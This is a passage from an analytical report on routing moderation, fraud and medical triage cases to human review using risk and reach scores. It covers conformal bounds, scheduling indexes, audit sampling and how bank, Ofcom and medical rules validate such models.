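A bank can often look up an upper bound on the loss that is more reliable than any forecast. The account balance or the daily transfer limit caps what a thief can take from a hijacked account. This bound is far above the likely loss for most customers, so using it for every payment would give investigators too many cases to review. It makes more sense for payments that also show some sign of a stolen password, such as a login from a new device.

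High estimates also help when the organization has little data about a type of case. Lykouris and Weng discuss "optimistic" rules, which send a type of post to review if the loss could plausibly be high given the few examples so far. If the posts turn out to be harmless, the reviews bring the estimate down and the extra reviewing stops. But these rules account only for a review's effect on the post itself, not for how its result would improve later automated decisions. Lykouris and Weng add a separate queue for posts whose labels would improve the classifier most. Reviewers take these posts first, and the queue holds only one at a time, which limits how much reviewing time they take.

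### Conformal prediction

The formula for the 90th percentile fails if the logarithm of views does not follow a bell curve or the log-spread is wrong. *Conformal prediction* avoids both assumptions by setting the bound from the model's past errors. Patel and Tewari (2026), in *Distribution-Free Robust Predict-Then-Optimize in Function Spaces*, use it for engineering design and describe its most common form, split conformal prediction. Applied to views, it could work as follows:

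1. Train the reach model on one set of past posts.
2. Forecast the views of a separate calibration set, and divide each post's actual views by its forecast.
3. Sort these ratios from smallest to largest. For a 90 percent bound with n calibration posts, take the ratio at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. Multiply every new forecast by that ratio.

With 999 calibration posts, the position is 900. If the 900th ratio is 7, a new post with a forecast of 2,000 views gets an upper bound of 14,000. On average, at least 90 percent of new posts will stay within their bounds, however poor the reach model is. A poor model produces larger bounds, which send more posts to review.

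Patel and Tewari describe turning such a range into a decision by choosing the action that does best in the worst case within the range. For routing, this means treating each post as if it will reach its upper bound. They cite a result that, for certain well-behaved problems, limits the gap between this worst-case loss and the loss from the best decision with perfect knowledge. The limit is proportional to the width of the range, so a very wide range gives only a weak guarantee.

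The 90 percent is an average over all posts, and the method can do much worse for some groups of posts. If 95 percent of posts come from established accounts and 92 percent of those stay within their bounds, the overall figure is still 90 percent even if only 52 percent of posts from new accounts stay within theirs. Calibrating new accounts separately fixes this disparity, provided the platform checks for it and has enough posts from new accounts.

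A more serious gap for routing is that the guarantee holds across all posts taken together and may fail for the ones that become popular. In the running example, about 6 percent of posts pass 10,000 views. If the bounds were too low for all of those posts and correct for the rest, they would hold for about 94 percent of posts and still satisfy the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't limit how far a post can exceed its bound.

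A platform can get a more useful guarantee by calibrating on past posts that passed 10,000 views. With 999 such posts, it can set the cutoff at the 100th lowest forecast. On average, at least 90 percent of future posts that pass 10,000 views will then have forecasts at or above the cutoff. In the running example, this would take about 42,000 reviews a day, more than four times the platform's capacity, but managers would at least know how many reviews a 90 percent catch rate requires.

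All of these guarantees require *exchangeability*, which means that new posts and calibration posts must be statistically interchangeable. A war or an election can suddenly break this condition, and so can offenders who change their methods. The calibration set also must contain full view counts, so it leaves out posts that the platform removed. A bound calibrated on ordinary posts may be too low for a violent video that the classifier misses.

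### Scoring again as evidence arrives

Updating a score takes computing time but no human review. The main choice is how often to do it. If a post's views double every hour, they grow 64-fold between updates when the platform updates the score every six hours, and twofold when it updates hourly. A platform can also update the score whenever something important happens, such as a very large account sharing the post.

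Once a platform updates its scores regularly, an uncertain case can sometimes wait. In the earlier example from *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs*, the text post does 10 units of harm at 2 per period. The video does 3 units at first and then, with equal probability, either no more or another 24 at 6 per period. In the full example, one of each arrives every period, and there is time for one review.

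Ranking by current harm or by expected remaining harm always puts the new video first, so reviewers never reach a text post. Harm on the platform then totals 10 units per period.

Suppose the reviewer instead waits one period to see whether each video spreads. Every video then does its first 3 units of harm, but only half of them spread and need a review. In the other half of periods, the reviewer can review a new text post. The average harm is 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 8 units per period, a fifth less than before with the same number of reviews.

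Waiting is better here because little harm happens in the first period and the uncertainty resolves quickly. If a new video would do more than 5 units of harm in its first period, the reviewer should look at it immediately. A patient who might stop breathing in the next ten minutes is an extreme case of this, so a nurse should not wait to see what happens.

### An index with capped future harm

The paper turns this reasoning into a general rule by assigning a value to a review. It compares the choice of whether to review a case now to a skier's choice between renting skis each day and buying them once. Leaving a case in the queue is like renting because the harm continues for another period, while reviewing it is like buying because it uses up a review but stops the harm.

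The price is the harm that the same review could prevent elsewhere. In the example it is 10, because a review not spent on a video can go to a new text post. However much future harm a case might do, the organization can stop it later for the price of one review, so future harm counts only up to that price:

priority = harm in this period + expected value of the smaller of (future harm, price of a review).

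| Case | Expected remaining harm | Priority when a review is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Video that has started to spread | 24 | 6 + 10 = 16 |
| New text post | 10 | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| New video | 15 | 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 8 |

The new video drops below the text post but jumps to the front of the queue if it spreads. This formula is the paper's simplified version, called HOARC. The full algorithm works out the best choice at each later step and gives the same three priorities here.

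The researchers proved that the full algorithm comes close to the best possible rule on a large, overloaded platform. The extra harm grows roughly with the square root of the platform's size, so with 100 times as many posts and reviewers, the total excess is about ten times as large and the excess per post is about a tenth as large. The proof assumes that the average numbers of new posts and reviewers stay constant and that the platform knows how posts tend to develop, which it doesn't need to know to rank them by current harm alone.

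For content moderation, the simplified priority becomes

probability of violation × (views in the last period + predicted further views, up to a ceiling).

With a ceiling of zero, the formula ranks cases by recent views, as Meta has done. Without a ceiling, it ranks them roughly by predicted remaining views. A platform that already has a reach model can reuse that model's training process and cap the target.

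### The YouTube simulation

The researchers used the daily view counts of 14,041 YouTube videos, half to train the forecasting model and half to test the formula. The model used only a video's age, its total views so far, and its views on each of the last three days. About 100 videos arrived on each of 500 simulated days, and reviewers could handle between 1 and 20 percent of them. The researchers averaged the results over 20 runs.

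The new formula cut violating views by at least 3.6 percent compared with ranking by recent views or by predicted remaining views. It could also match those methods' results with 11 to 20 percent fewer reviewer hours. The percentage saving in hours is larger because extra reviews bring diminishing returns, so the other two methods would need many more reviews to reduce views even slightly.

These results are better evidence for the ceiling on predicted views than the smaller forecasting errors reported earlier, which came partly from removing the largest values.

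The researchers also ran a version that used each video's actual future views, up to the same ceiling. It did far better than the version that used forecasts. They attribute the gap partly to weaknesses in the forecasting model and partly to chance, which no model could remove. Changing the routing rule therefore recovers only some of the performance lost to bad forecasts.

The simulation assigned each video a random violation probability between 0 and 1, then used that probability to decide whether the video broke the rules. About half the videos were therefore violations, regardless of content, and the probabilities were perfectly calibrated. On a real platform, violating posts may spread differently from other posts and the classifier makes confident errors, so the savings could be much smaller or larger than 11 to 20 percent.

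Further simulations relaxed some of these conditions. The advantage remained when the researchers randomly distorted the probabilities, but was weaker on synthetic data resembling online ads. When the platform began with an inaccurate belief about violations and corrected it over time, the formula did much better if it accounted for those expected corrections. That version requires data on how the probability of violation changes, which is more expensive to collect.

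Speed may matter more than any of this. The simulation followed videos for up to 237 days and updated their scores daily, but a typical Facebook post gets nearly all its views within a few days. A social network that waited a day to see how such a post develops would lose much of the benefit of reviewing it, so it would have to wait only minutes or hours.

### Holding a case while its stakes are unclear

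Waiting is less dangerous if the organization can limit the harm in the meantime. A platform can stop recommending a post, and a bank can delay a payment.

British regulation is moving toward such holds for posts. In June 2025, Ofcom proposed that, for users in general, platforms should not recommend material that shows signs of being illegal "unless and until it has been reviewed". In its *Statement* (2026), published on November 16, Ofcom decided to recommend that certain services remove illegal content from children's recommender feeds. *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026), the responsible minister's statement to Parliament, confirms that this covers suspected illegal content "while it is assessed". The change takes effect 21 days after Ofcom issues the amended code, which it may do if neither House objects within 40 days.

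Holding a post back only from children's feeds makes a mistaken hold less harmful, because adults can still see a lawful post. It also leaves adults exposed to harmful posts that are waiting for review.

Whether a hold is worthwhile depends on how many innocent cases it catches. A platform should hold a group of posts only if

probability of violation × harm prevented > probability of no violation × loss from holding a lawful post.

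If one in ten of the held posts breaks the rules, the platform restricts nine lawful posts for each violating one. Holding them is justified only if the harm prevented by holding a violating post is more than nine times the harm done by holding a lawful one. That is easy to argue for incitement during a riot but hard for a mild insult.

Holding a lawful post does more harm the longer the hold lasts, and holds can lengthen quickly. If software holds 1,000 posts an hour and reviewers clear 800, 4,800 posts are waiting after a day, and a new one has to wait six hours. By then, a news report may have lost most of its audience. The Urdu-language newspaper's report, which Meta removed, would be especially vulnerable to long holds, because software tends to flag posts about the Taliban and few reviewers read Urdu. A time limit on holds keeps them from becoming removals that nobody decided on, but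 it also releases harmful posts that nobody has reviewed.

A hold on recommendations also hides how far the post would have spread, so its low view count may look reassuring. Showing the post to a tenth of its usual audience would give some evidence of its reach, but multiplying the resulting views by ten would still underestimate that reach, because it would miss views from shares by people who never saw the post.

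Crises make holds both more useful and riskier, because harmful posts spread faster and queues grow longer. *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a tracker by the law firm Reed Smith, reports that under crisis measures that came into force on November 2, 2026, certain services should have a written plan for surges of illegal or harmful content. The UK science and technology department's *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments (No. 2) to the Illegal Content Codes* lists the plan, a channel for law enforcement and an analysis afterwards. None of these requires platforms to slow posts. About 50 organizations and individuals commented. Support was broad, but some were concerned about how widely or precisely Ofcom had defined a crisis. The same objection would apply to any rule that expands holds in an emergency, because a vague trigger could restrict lawful posts about the emergency.

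Delaying a payment prevents the whole loss until the delay ends, whereas a slowed post still reaches some people. But the bank learns nothing by waiting unless it contacts the customer or another victim reports the same recipient. A scammer who is coaching the customer may also wait out the delay.

If 1 percent of delayed payments are fraudulent, the bank inconveniences 99 genuine customers for each fraud. Suppose a delay prevents a €1,000 loss when the payment is fraudulent and costs the customer €5 on average when it is genuine. The delay is worthwhile if the probability of fraud is above about 0.5 percent, before counting the cost of an investigation. If the delay costs a genuine customer €50, perhaps because customers miss deadlines, the threshold rises to almost 5 percent.

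### Reassessing patients who wait

Patients need new scores while they wait because their conditions can change. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems* cites a 2022 model by Yue Hu, Carri Chan and a colleague in which waiting patients move at random between a moderate and an urgent condition. Their rule for choosing the next patient uses both the patient's current condition and the chance that it will change. A moderate patient who is likely to get worse can therefore deserve earlier care than the triage level suggests.

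Rescoring a patient takes a nurse's time, unlike rescoring a post. If 30 people are waiting and each check takes three minutes, checking everyone hourly takes 90 minutes of nursing time per hour. Checking only the ten with a risk factor takes 30 minutes, but a patient who deteriorates without a listed risk factor may go unnoticed. Automatic monitors could watch more patients, but responding to false alarms would take up some of the nursing time saved.

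### Matching the rule to the error

No single rule covers every way in which a stakes score can be wrong, and some errors escape them all.

| What is wrong with the score | Rule that helps most | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| It is low for a severe kind of case that staff can define in advance | Floor | One review for every case of that kind |
| It ignores severity when the audience is small | Constant added to the forecast | No extra reviews, but other cases wait longer |
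| It is much less certain for some cases than for others | Upper bound | About seven times as many reviews at the 90th percentile in the example, or the same number in a different order |
| It was reasonable at first, but the case has changed | Frequent rescoring | Computing or nursing time, and any harm between updates |
| It averages very different outcomes that will soon become distinguishable | Capped future harm with frequent rescoring | No extra reviews, but some harm while waiting |
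| It is doubtful, and great harm could happen before a reviewer is free | Temporary hold | A review for each held case, and delay for innocent people |
| It is confidently low, and the case looks ordinary until the harm is done | None of these; random review of low-scored cases can show how often it happens | A fixed number of reviews, most of them of harmless cases |

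## Testing a stakes model, and whether it needs the same validation as the classifier

Reviewing a random sample of low-scored cases can show how often a stakes model misses something serious. This review is needed even for accurate models, because a model can do well on the usual measures of accuracy while missing every grave case.

### How average accuracy hides the worst misses

Suppose a test set contains 100,000 rule-breaking posts, all equally severe. 99,900 are ordinary posts that average 1,000 views and never get fewer than 20. The other 100 get a million views each. The model predicts the exact number of views for every ordinary post but only ten views for each viral one. Reviewers can read the 10,000 posts with the highest forecasts.

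| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median percentage error | 0 |
| Average error on a logarithmic scale | A factor of 1.01 |
| Pairs of posts in the right order | 99.8% |
| Rank correlation (Kendall's tau) | 0.996 |
| Viral posts that reach a reviewer | 0 of 100 |
| Share of all views in the low band | More than half |

The rank correlation is nearly perfect because only 0.2 percent of all pairs consist of a viral post and an ordinary one. The median error doesn't reflect the viral posts at all. The average error, about 1,000 views per post, would at least look suspicious. But it would be almost the same if the model had wrongly predicted a million views for 100 ordinary posts, which would waste 100 reviews and do little other damage.

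Real models' errors are less regular than this. Still, a rank correlation, such as the 0.821 for Meta's reach model, does not measure how many viral posts the model would keep from reviewers.

### A test procedure

Before looking at any results, the organization should write down which outcomes count as grave and how many misses it will accept. It can then run six tests, using the same cutoff and number of reviewers it uses in practice.

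**Recall of the gravest cases** is the share of grave cases that score high enough for review. The nurses in the Kaiser study had a recall of 65.9 percent for critically ill patients. This figure needs to be compared with the share of all cases reviewed, because reviewers who read a random tenth of all cases would find a tenth of the grave ones.

The share of total harm in the low band reflects differences in reach that recall ignores, since recall gives a post with 200,000 views the same weight as one with 20 million. If a platform catches 95 grave posts with 200,000 views each and misses five with 20 million each, its recall is 95 percent, but the five missed posts account for 84 percent of the views.

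**Calibration in the upper tail.** The model should estimate each case's chance of becoming grave. If 10 million low-band posts have an average estimated chance of one in 10,000, about 1,000 of them should become grave. If 3,000 do, the average estimate for these posts is a third of what it should be, even if the model is well calibrated overall.

To test calibration, the organization has to group cases by forecast and compare each group's forecasts with how often its posts went viral. Even a perfect model would fail a test that looked only at viral posts and checked whether their forecasts were high enough, because some posts with a true chance of one in 10,000 do go viral. If calibration is good but recall is still poor, the model is making sound use of its inputs, and the organization needs better information or more reviewers.

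Results should be broken down by group, language and site, because a high overall recall can hide a low one. Suppose a platform catches 900 of 1,000 grave posts, made up of 892 of the 980 in its main languages and 8 of the 20 in Urdu. Recall is then 91 percent in the main languages and 40 percent in Urdu. With only 20 Urdu posts, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19 to 64 percent, but even 64 is far below 91. Hospitals need the same breakdown by site, since undertriage varied threefold among Kaiser's departments.

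To catch drift, the organization should test the model on cases newer than its training cases and repeat the tests as conditions change. It can also monitor the model's scores, which are available immediately. If the share of posts scoring above the cutoff falls from 2 to 1 percent overnight, either the week is unusually quiet or an input has broken.

The organization should run the classifier and the stakes model on the same cases and count the grave cases that both miss, because their errors may coincide. The test needs a fair number of grave cases that the classifier got wrong. If the stakes model catches 5 of 10 such cases, its true catch rate could be anywhere from 19 to 81 percent. If it catches 15 of 50, the range narrows to between 18 and 45 percent.

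Cases that both models miss rarely reach a reviewer, so they are hard to collect. Staff can create test cases by changing the wording, account or payment size in known serious cases, then running them through both models without showing them to users. This tests only the changes that staff think of.

### What an audit sample can show

An *audit sample* is a set of cases that reviewers draw at random from the low band to find what the system missed. Suppose the low band contains 10 million posts a day, and reviewers check 3,000 of them and find nothing grave.

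If a share p of the posts is grave, the chance that 3,000 random posts include none is (1 − p)^3,000. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.1 percent. Finding no grave posts in the sample therefore rules out rates above 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence, but 0.1 percent of 10 million posts a day is still 10,000 grave posts.

A shortcut known as the rule of three gives nearly the same answer:

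highest plausible rate = 3 / number of reviews that found nothing.

| Grave posts a day that the sample still allows | Reviews needed, with nothing found |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 100 | 300,000 |
| 10 | 3,000,000 |

At a minute per post, 300,000 reviews take 5,000 hours. A platform could spread them over 100 days, but the result would be an average over that period, so a failure in the last week would barely affect it.

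If reviewers find one grave post in the 3,000 reviews, the best estimate is about 3,300 a day and the upper limit rises to about 16,000. These figures also assume that reviewers recognize every grave post they see. If they recognize only 80 percent and find none in 3,000 reviews, the upper limit is 12,500 a day instead of 10,000.

*Stratified sampling* divides the low band into groups and checks a larger share of the riskier ones. Suppose 100,000 posts in the band come from new accounts discussing a story in the news, and 500 of these are grave. The other 9.9 million posts include 100 grave ones. A simple random sample of 3,000 posts from the whole band has an 84 percent chance of missing all 600 grave posts.

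If reviewers instead take 1,500 posts from each group, they should find seven or eight grave posts among the new accounts. To estimate the total, they scale up each group separately:

grave posts in a group = size of group × share of its sample that is grave.

Finding eight grave posts among the new accounts would give an estimate of 533. But finding none in the other 1,500 reviews would still allow for about 20,000 grave posts in the larger group, twice the limit from the simple sample. Stratifying makes it easier to find grave cases where staff expect them, but weakens the guarantee about everything else.

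### Waiting for the outcome

Once outcomes are known, an audit can set a much lower limit with fewer reviews. Suppose a post counts as grave if it breaks the rules and gets more than 100,000 views. A month later, the platform's logs show that 10,000 of the 10 million posts scored low on a given day passed that number, so only those can be grave. If reviewers check a random 1,000 of them and find no violations, the low band held at most about 30 grave posts that day. This limit is more than 300 times lower than before, and it took a third of the reviews.

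Post B, with its two million views, would have been among the 10,000. A hospital can similarly read the files of patients who were rated low urgency but ended up in intensive care or came back within three days. A bank can start with the frauds customers reported on payments it never reviewed.

The method finds only harm that leaves a trace in the records. It would miss a threat that only its victim read, so random samples are still needed for such cases. It also doesn't help with posts that the platform removed early, because the full audience they would have reached can't be observed.

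Waiting a month for fraud reports also means auditing the model as it was a month ago. But recent cases can look safer than they are because customers have had less time to report fraud. If customers usually report 80 percent of frauds within 30 days, 100 reports by day 30 imply about 125 frauds. A bank that compares this month's payments with last year's should count only the frauds that customers reported within the same number of days after payment.

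### Arguments for equal, lighter and stricter validation

The main argument for equal validation is that a low stakes score can remove the human review that the classifier's safety depends on. Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 grave errors a month and reviewers correct the 800 that reach them. If the stakes model's recall on those errors falls from 80 to 60 percent, the number left uncorrected doubles from 200 to 400. Revalidating the classifier would not reveal the problem, because the classifier has not changed. Where the routing rule multiplies probability by loss, there is also no mathematical reason to test one number more carefully than the other.

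Many stakes scores only put cases in order, which is a good argument for validating them less strictly than the classifier when staff finish the queue. If staff finish it every four hours, a wrong score adds at most four hours of harm. But if they never finish it, the cases at the bottom get no review, as happened to the Urdu-language newspaper's post.

Another reply is that an early mistake may not last, because software revises many scores. That is true of a post whose views begin to climb, but revision doesn't help a patient whom nobody examines again or a payment that has already left the bank.

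Simple rules are also easy for anyone to understand. A bank's staff can see what "review every payment above €10,000" does without a statistical study. But they would need data on outcomes to know how many account thefts begin with a €50 payment, which the rule would not send to review.

A more serious objection is that testing uses reviews that could otherwise prevent harm. If a review at the top of the queue prevents 5,000 views of harmful content, using 3,000 reviews for an audit lets through 15 million views. A platform might reasonably accept that once a quarter but not every day. Audits that start from known outcomes let through fewer harmful views, so they are preferable where they work.

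The argument for stricter validation is that a stakes model gets less feedback from the public. When a classifier wrongly removes a post or blocks a payment, the user often complains, but a person whose case wrongly got a low score usually does not know the score exists. Some victims report the harm itself, but many people who see incitement approve of it, and a patient who dies at home may never appear in the hospital's records.

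A classifier's missed violations are just as likely to go unnoticed, so the relevant distinction is between errors that inconvenience someone immediately and errors that let harm through. When a stakes model is used as a safety check, nearly all of its dangerous errors let harm through. This supports spending more of the stakes model's testing budget on audits, but it doesn't mean every other test must be stricter too.

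### Basel's rules on the size of a loss

Lending is the closest precedent, because lenders calculate expected loss by multiplying the probability of default, the amount exposed and the share of it that would be lost. Under the Basel Framework, the international banking standards published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank may, with its supervisor's approval, use its own estimates to calculate how much capital it must hold.

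Under the framework's advanced approach, a bank must compare all three estimates with actual outcomes and update the analysis at least once a year. The bank must raise its estimates if losses keep exceeding them. The rules for estimating the size of the loss are in some respects stricter than those for estimating its probability.

| Requirement | Probability of default | Share lost | Exposure at default |
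|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum history, loans to companies | 5 years | 7 years | 7 years |
| Minimum history, retail loans | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Margin for error | Larger when data are poor | Larger when data are poor | Larger still if defaults and exposures tend to rise together |
| Bad economic times | History must include good and bad years | Estimate must reflect a downturn where relevant | Estimate must reflect a downturn if that is more conservative |

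Several details address problems that also affect posts and payments. A bank that estimates exposure with a median must confirm that the result is no lower than a conservative estimate of the long-run average. If the bank had already blocked some borrowers from borrowing more, it should generally not apply their data to borrowers with no known problems. Similarly, a platform should not learn reach from videos it removed. The loss must include the cost of collecting the debt, even if the bank records it elsewhere in its accounts.

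The precedent has limits. Capital has to cover a whole portfolio, so the rules compare averages within groups of loans, and a bank could pass while failing to identify its worst individual loans. The method also works poorly for rare events, because a group with no defaults provides little evidence about the true default rate. BIS (2026) has separate guidelines on validating portfolios with few defaults.

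### The US guidance on model risk

American bank regulators have moved toward lighter treatment of less important models. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. It replaced SR 11-7, the guidance that had applied since 2011.

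The guidance ties the depth of validation to a model's *materiality*, which depends on its exposure (how much business its output affects) and its purpose. A bank may treat a model as immaterial and do little more than list it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. More material models need "more comprehensive and rigorous oversight".

A stakes model that controls access to human review could easily count as material under this definition, but each bank decides that for itself. The guidance also advises banks to look at risk across models that depend on each other or share data and assumptions, which is a good reason to test the stakes model and the classifier together.

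Many stakes scores would fall outside the guidance because its definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The guidance would normally cover a bank's fraud classifier, but probably not a rule that sends payments above €10,000 to an investigator. The bank could therefore validate the classifier thoroughly without ever testing the rule that determines which decisions people check.

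Generative and agentic AI are also outside the scope, because the regulators consider them new and fast-changing. The guidance therefore doesn't cover a language model that reads a customer's messages and estimates how much a scam will cost. Under the guidance, banks should still choose suitable controls for tools it doesn't cover. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies also planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

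The guidance is not binding and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

### Ofcom's rule on the order of review

Ofcom's December 2024 code on illegal content makes stakes a formal part of moderation but does not call for any test of how well a platform estimates them. Ofcom dropped the word "virality" because different companies use it to mean different things, according to *Volume 2 service design and user choice*, its explanation of the code.

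A platform can now consider either how many UK users an item could reach or how many have already seen it. These two measures can rank the same items very differently, as the old insult and the fake cure showed. In the same document, Ofcom notes that TikTok has started using a video's expected reach, based on the account's following, to help decide what happens to the video. Under the code, TikTok could use that estimate without checking how often it is wrong.

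Elsewhere in the code, Ofcom recommends that large or multi-risk services set targets for the accuracy of their moderation decisions and measure their performance against them. For software that matches images to known child sexual abuse material, it recommends reviewing the balance between false matches and missed ones at least every six months. By contrast, the measure on the order of review contains no accuracy target and no schedule for checking accuracy.

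Under a separate measure, large services with several kinds of risk should have an independent internal function that checks whether their safety measures work. This function might fill part of the gap by auditing the low band, although the code does not mention such audits.

Ofcom's accuracy targets may not reveal cases wrongly scored as low-stakes either. Ofcom estimates that a smaller service could track its performance for about £8,000 to £16,000 if it judged accuracy solely from users' appeals, but users do not appeal against stakes scores they never see. User reports are also unreliable. Ofcom cites Trustpilot's finding that only 12.4 percent of consumers' reports in 2021 were accurate.

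Ofcom has reasons for its restraint. Refuge, a domestic abuse charity, argued that so-called honor-based abuse can do great harm without spreading, and Ofcom agreed that reach should not outweigh everything else. A compulsory test of view forecasts could push platforms to concentrate on reach, the one kind of stakes they can easily count. But a platform could also test for missed threats and abuse, using random samples instead of view counts.

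The latest changes mostly concern detection and child protection. *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026), from the UK's Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), includes a new draft code on technology for detecting unknown illegal content. Ofcom's summary of its November decisions does not mention the order of review.

### Rules for medical triage software

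Medical regulators come closest to testing a stakes score as a product in its own right. The US Food and Drug Administration has a category for software that checks medical images for urgent findings and alerts a specialist (21 CFR 892.2080). The maker must show that the software improves triage, for example by getting urgent scans to a specialist sooner. The test data must include enough patients from important subgroups to measure performance in each.

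The category covers only software that leaves every scan in the queue, so a patient whom the software overlooks still gets the usual review. This removes much of the danger of a low score, although a scan can still wait longer than usual if others keep moving ahead of it.

American law also exempts some software that advises health professionals, but not software that advises patients directly. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, one condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. This safeguard is reasonable for patients the software flags, but weaker for those at the bottom of the list, because a busy doctor may have no reason to question the recommendations for them.

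European rules put more weight on the possible harm. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 places software in a higher class if decisions based on it could cause serious deterioration in someone's health, and in the highest class if they could cause death or irreversible harm. The EU's AI Act lists emergency patient triage systems as high-risk.

These laws apply to software, so a nurse can use the Emergency Severity Index on paper without a regulator's approval. As with the US banking guidance, a simple procedure can be exempt from tests required of a statistical model that does the same job.

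### Matching validation to what a low score does

These precedents suggest a rule that depends on what happens to a case after a low score, whatever kind of model produced it.

| What happens after a low score | Minimum validation |
|---|---|
| A person still reviews the case before much harm is done | Check the waiting times of grave cases |
| A person reviews it only if a user report or a new score brings it back | Measure recall and harm in the low band, and test how often the case does come back |
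| Nobody reviews it | Validate to the same standard as the classifier, with a joint test and regular audits |

The rule gives sensible answers in some familiar cases. A radiology tool that leaves every scan in a queue that doctors finish promptly belongs in the first row. The €10,000 gate belongs in the third, because a smaller payment can leave the bank without anyone looking at it. The newspaper's post also belonged in the third row, although Meta's queue for mistaken removals appears to fit the first by design. The organization therefore has to record how many low-scored cases a person reviewed in time, since the number may be much lower than one would expect from the system's design.

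A case can also change rows without any change to the software. If a platform halves its review staff, a queue that reviewers used to finish in a day may never empty. The Federal Reserve's advice to watch for conditions that make a minor model material applies here. A platform could require full validation whenever, say, more than 5 percent of low-scored cases expire without review.

The rule is too strict when the worst possible outcome is mild. Reviewers may never see a low-scored advertisement for fake sunglasses, but a full joint test of its view forecast would be a poor use of their time. The organization can set a lighter standard for such categories, as long as the software reliably distinguishes them from more serious ones.

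It can also require too little validation if the organization applies it to each model separately. Suppose a platform has 100 small routing rules for different countries and languages, and each misses one grave post a day. Each rule would seem to deserve little attention on its own, but together they would miss 100 grave posts a day. An audit of the whole low band would include the misses from all the rules.

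Small organizations see too few grave cases to measure recall. A rural hospital might have only ten critically ill patients a month. It could combine its records with those of similar hospitals, as Basel allows banks to do when their loans and rating methods are comparable. BIS also requires banks with less data to make more conservative estimates. If a hospital has no comparable records to use and can't show that its low-rated patients can safely wait, it could similarly lower its cutoff and have nurses recheck more of those patients.
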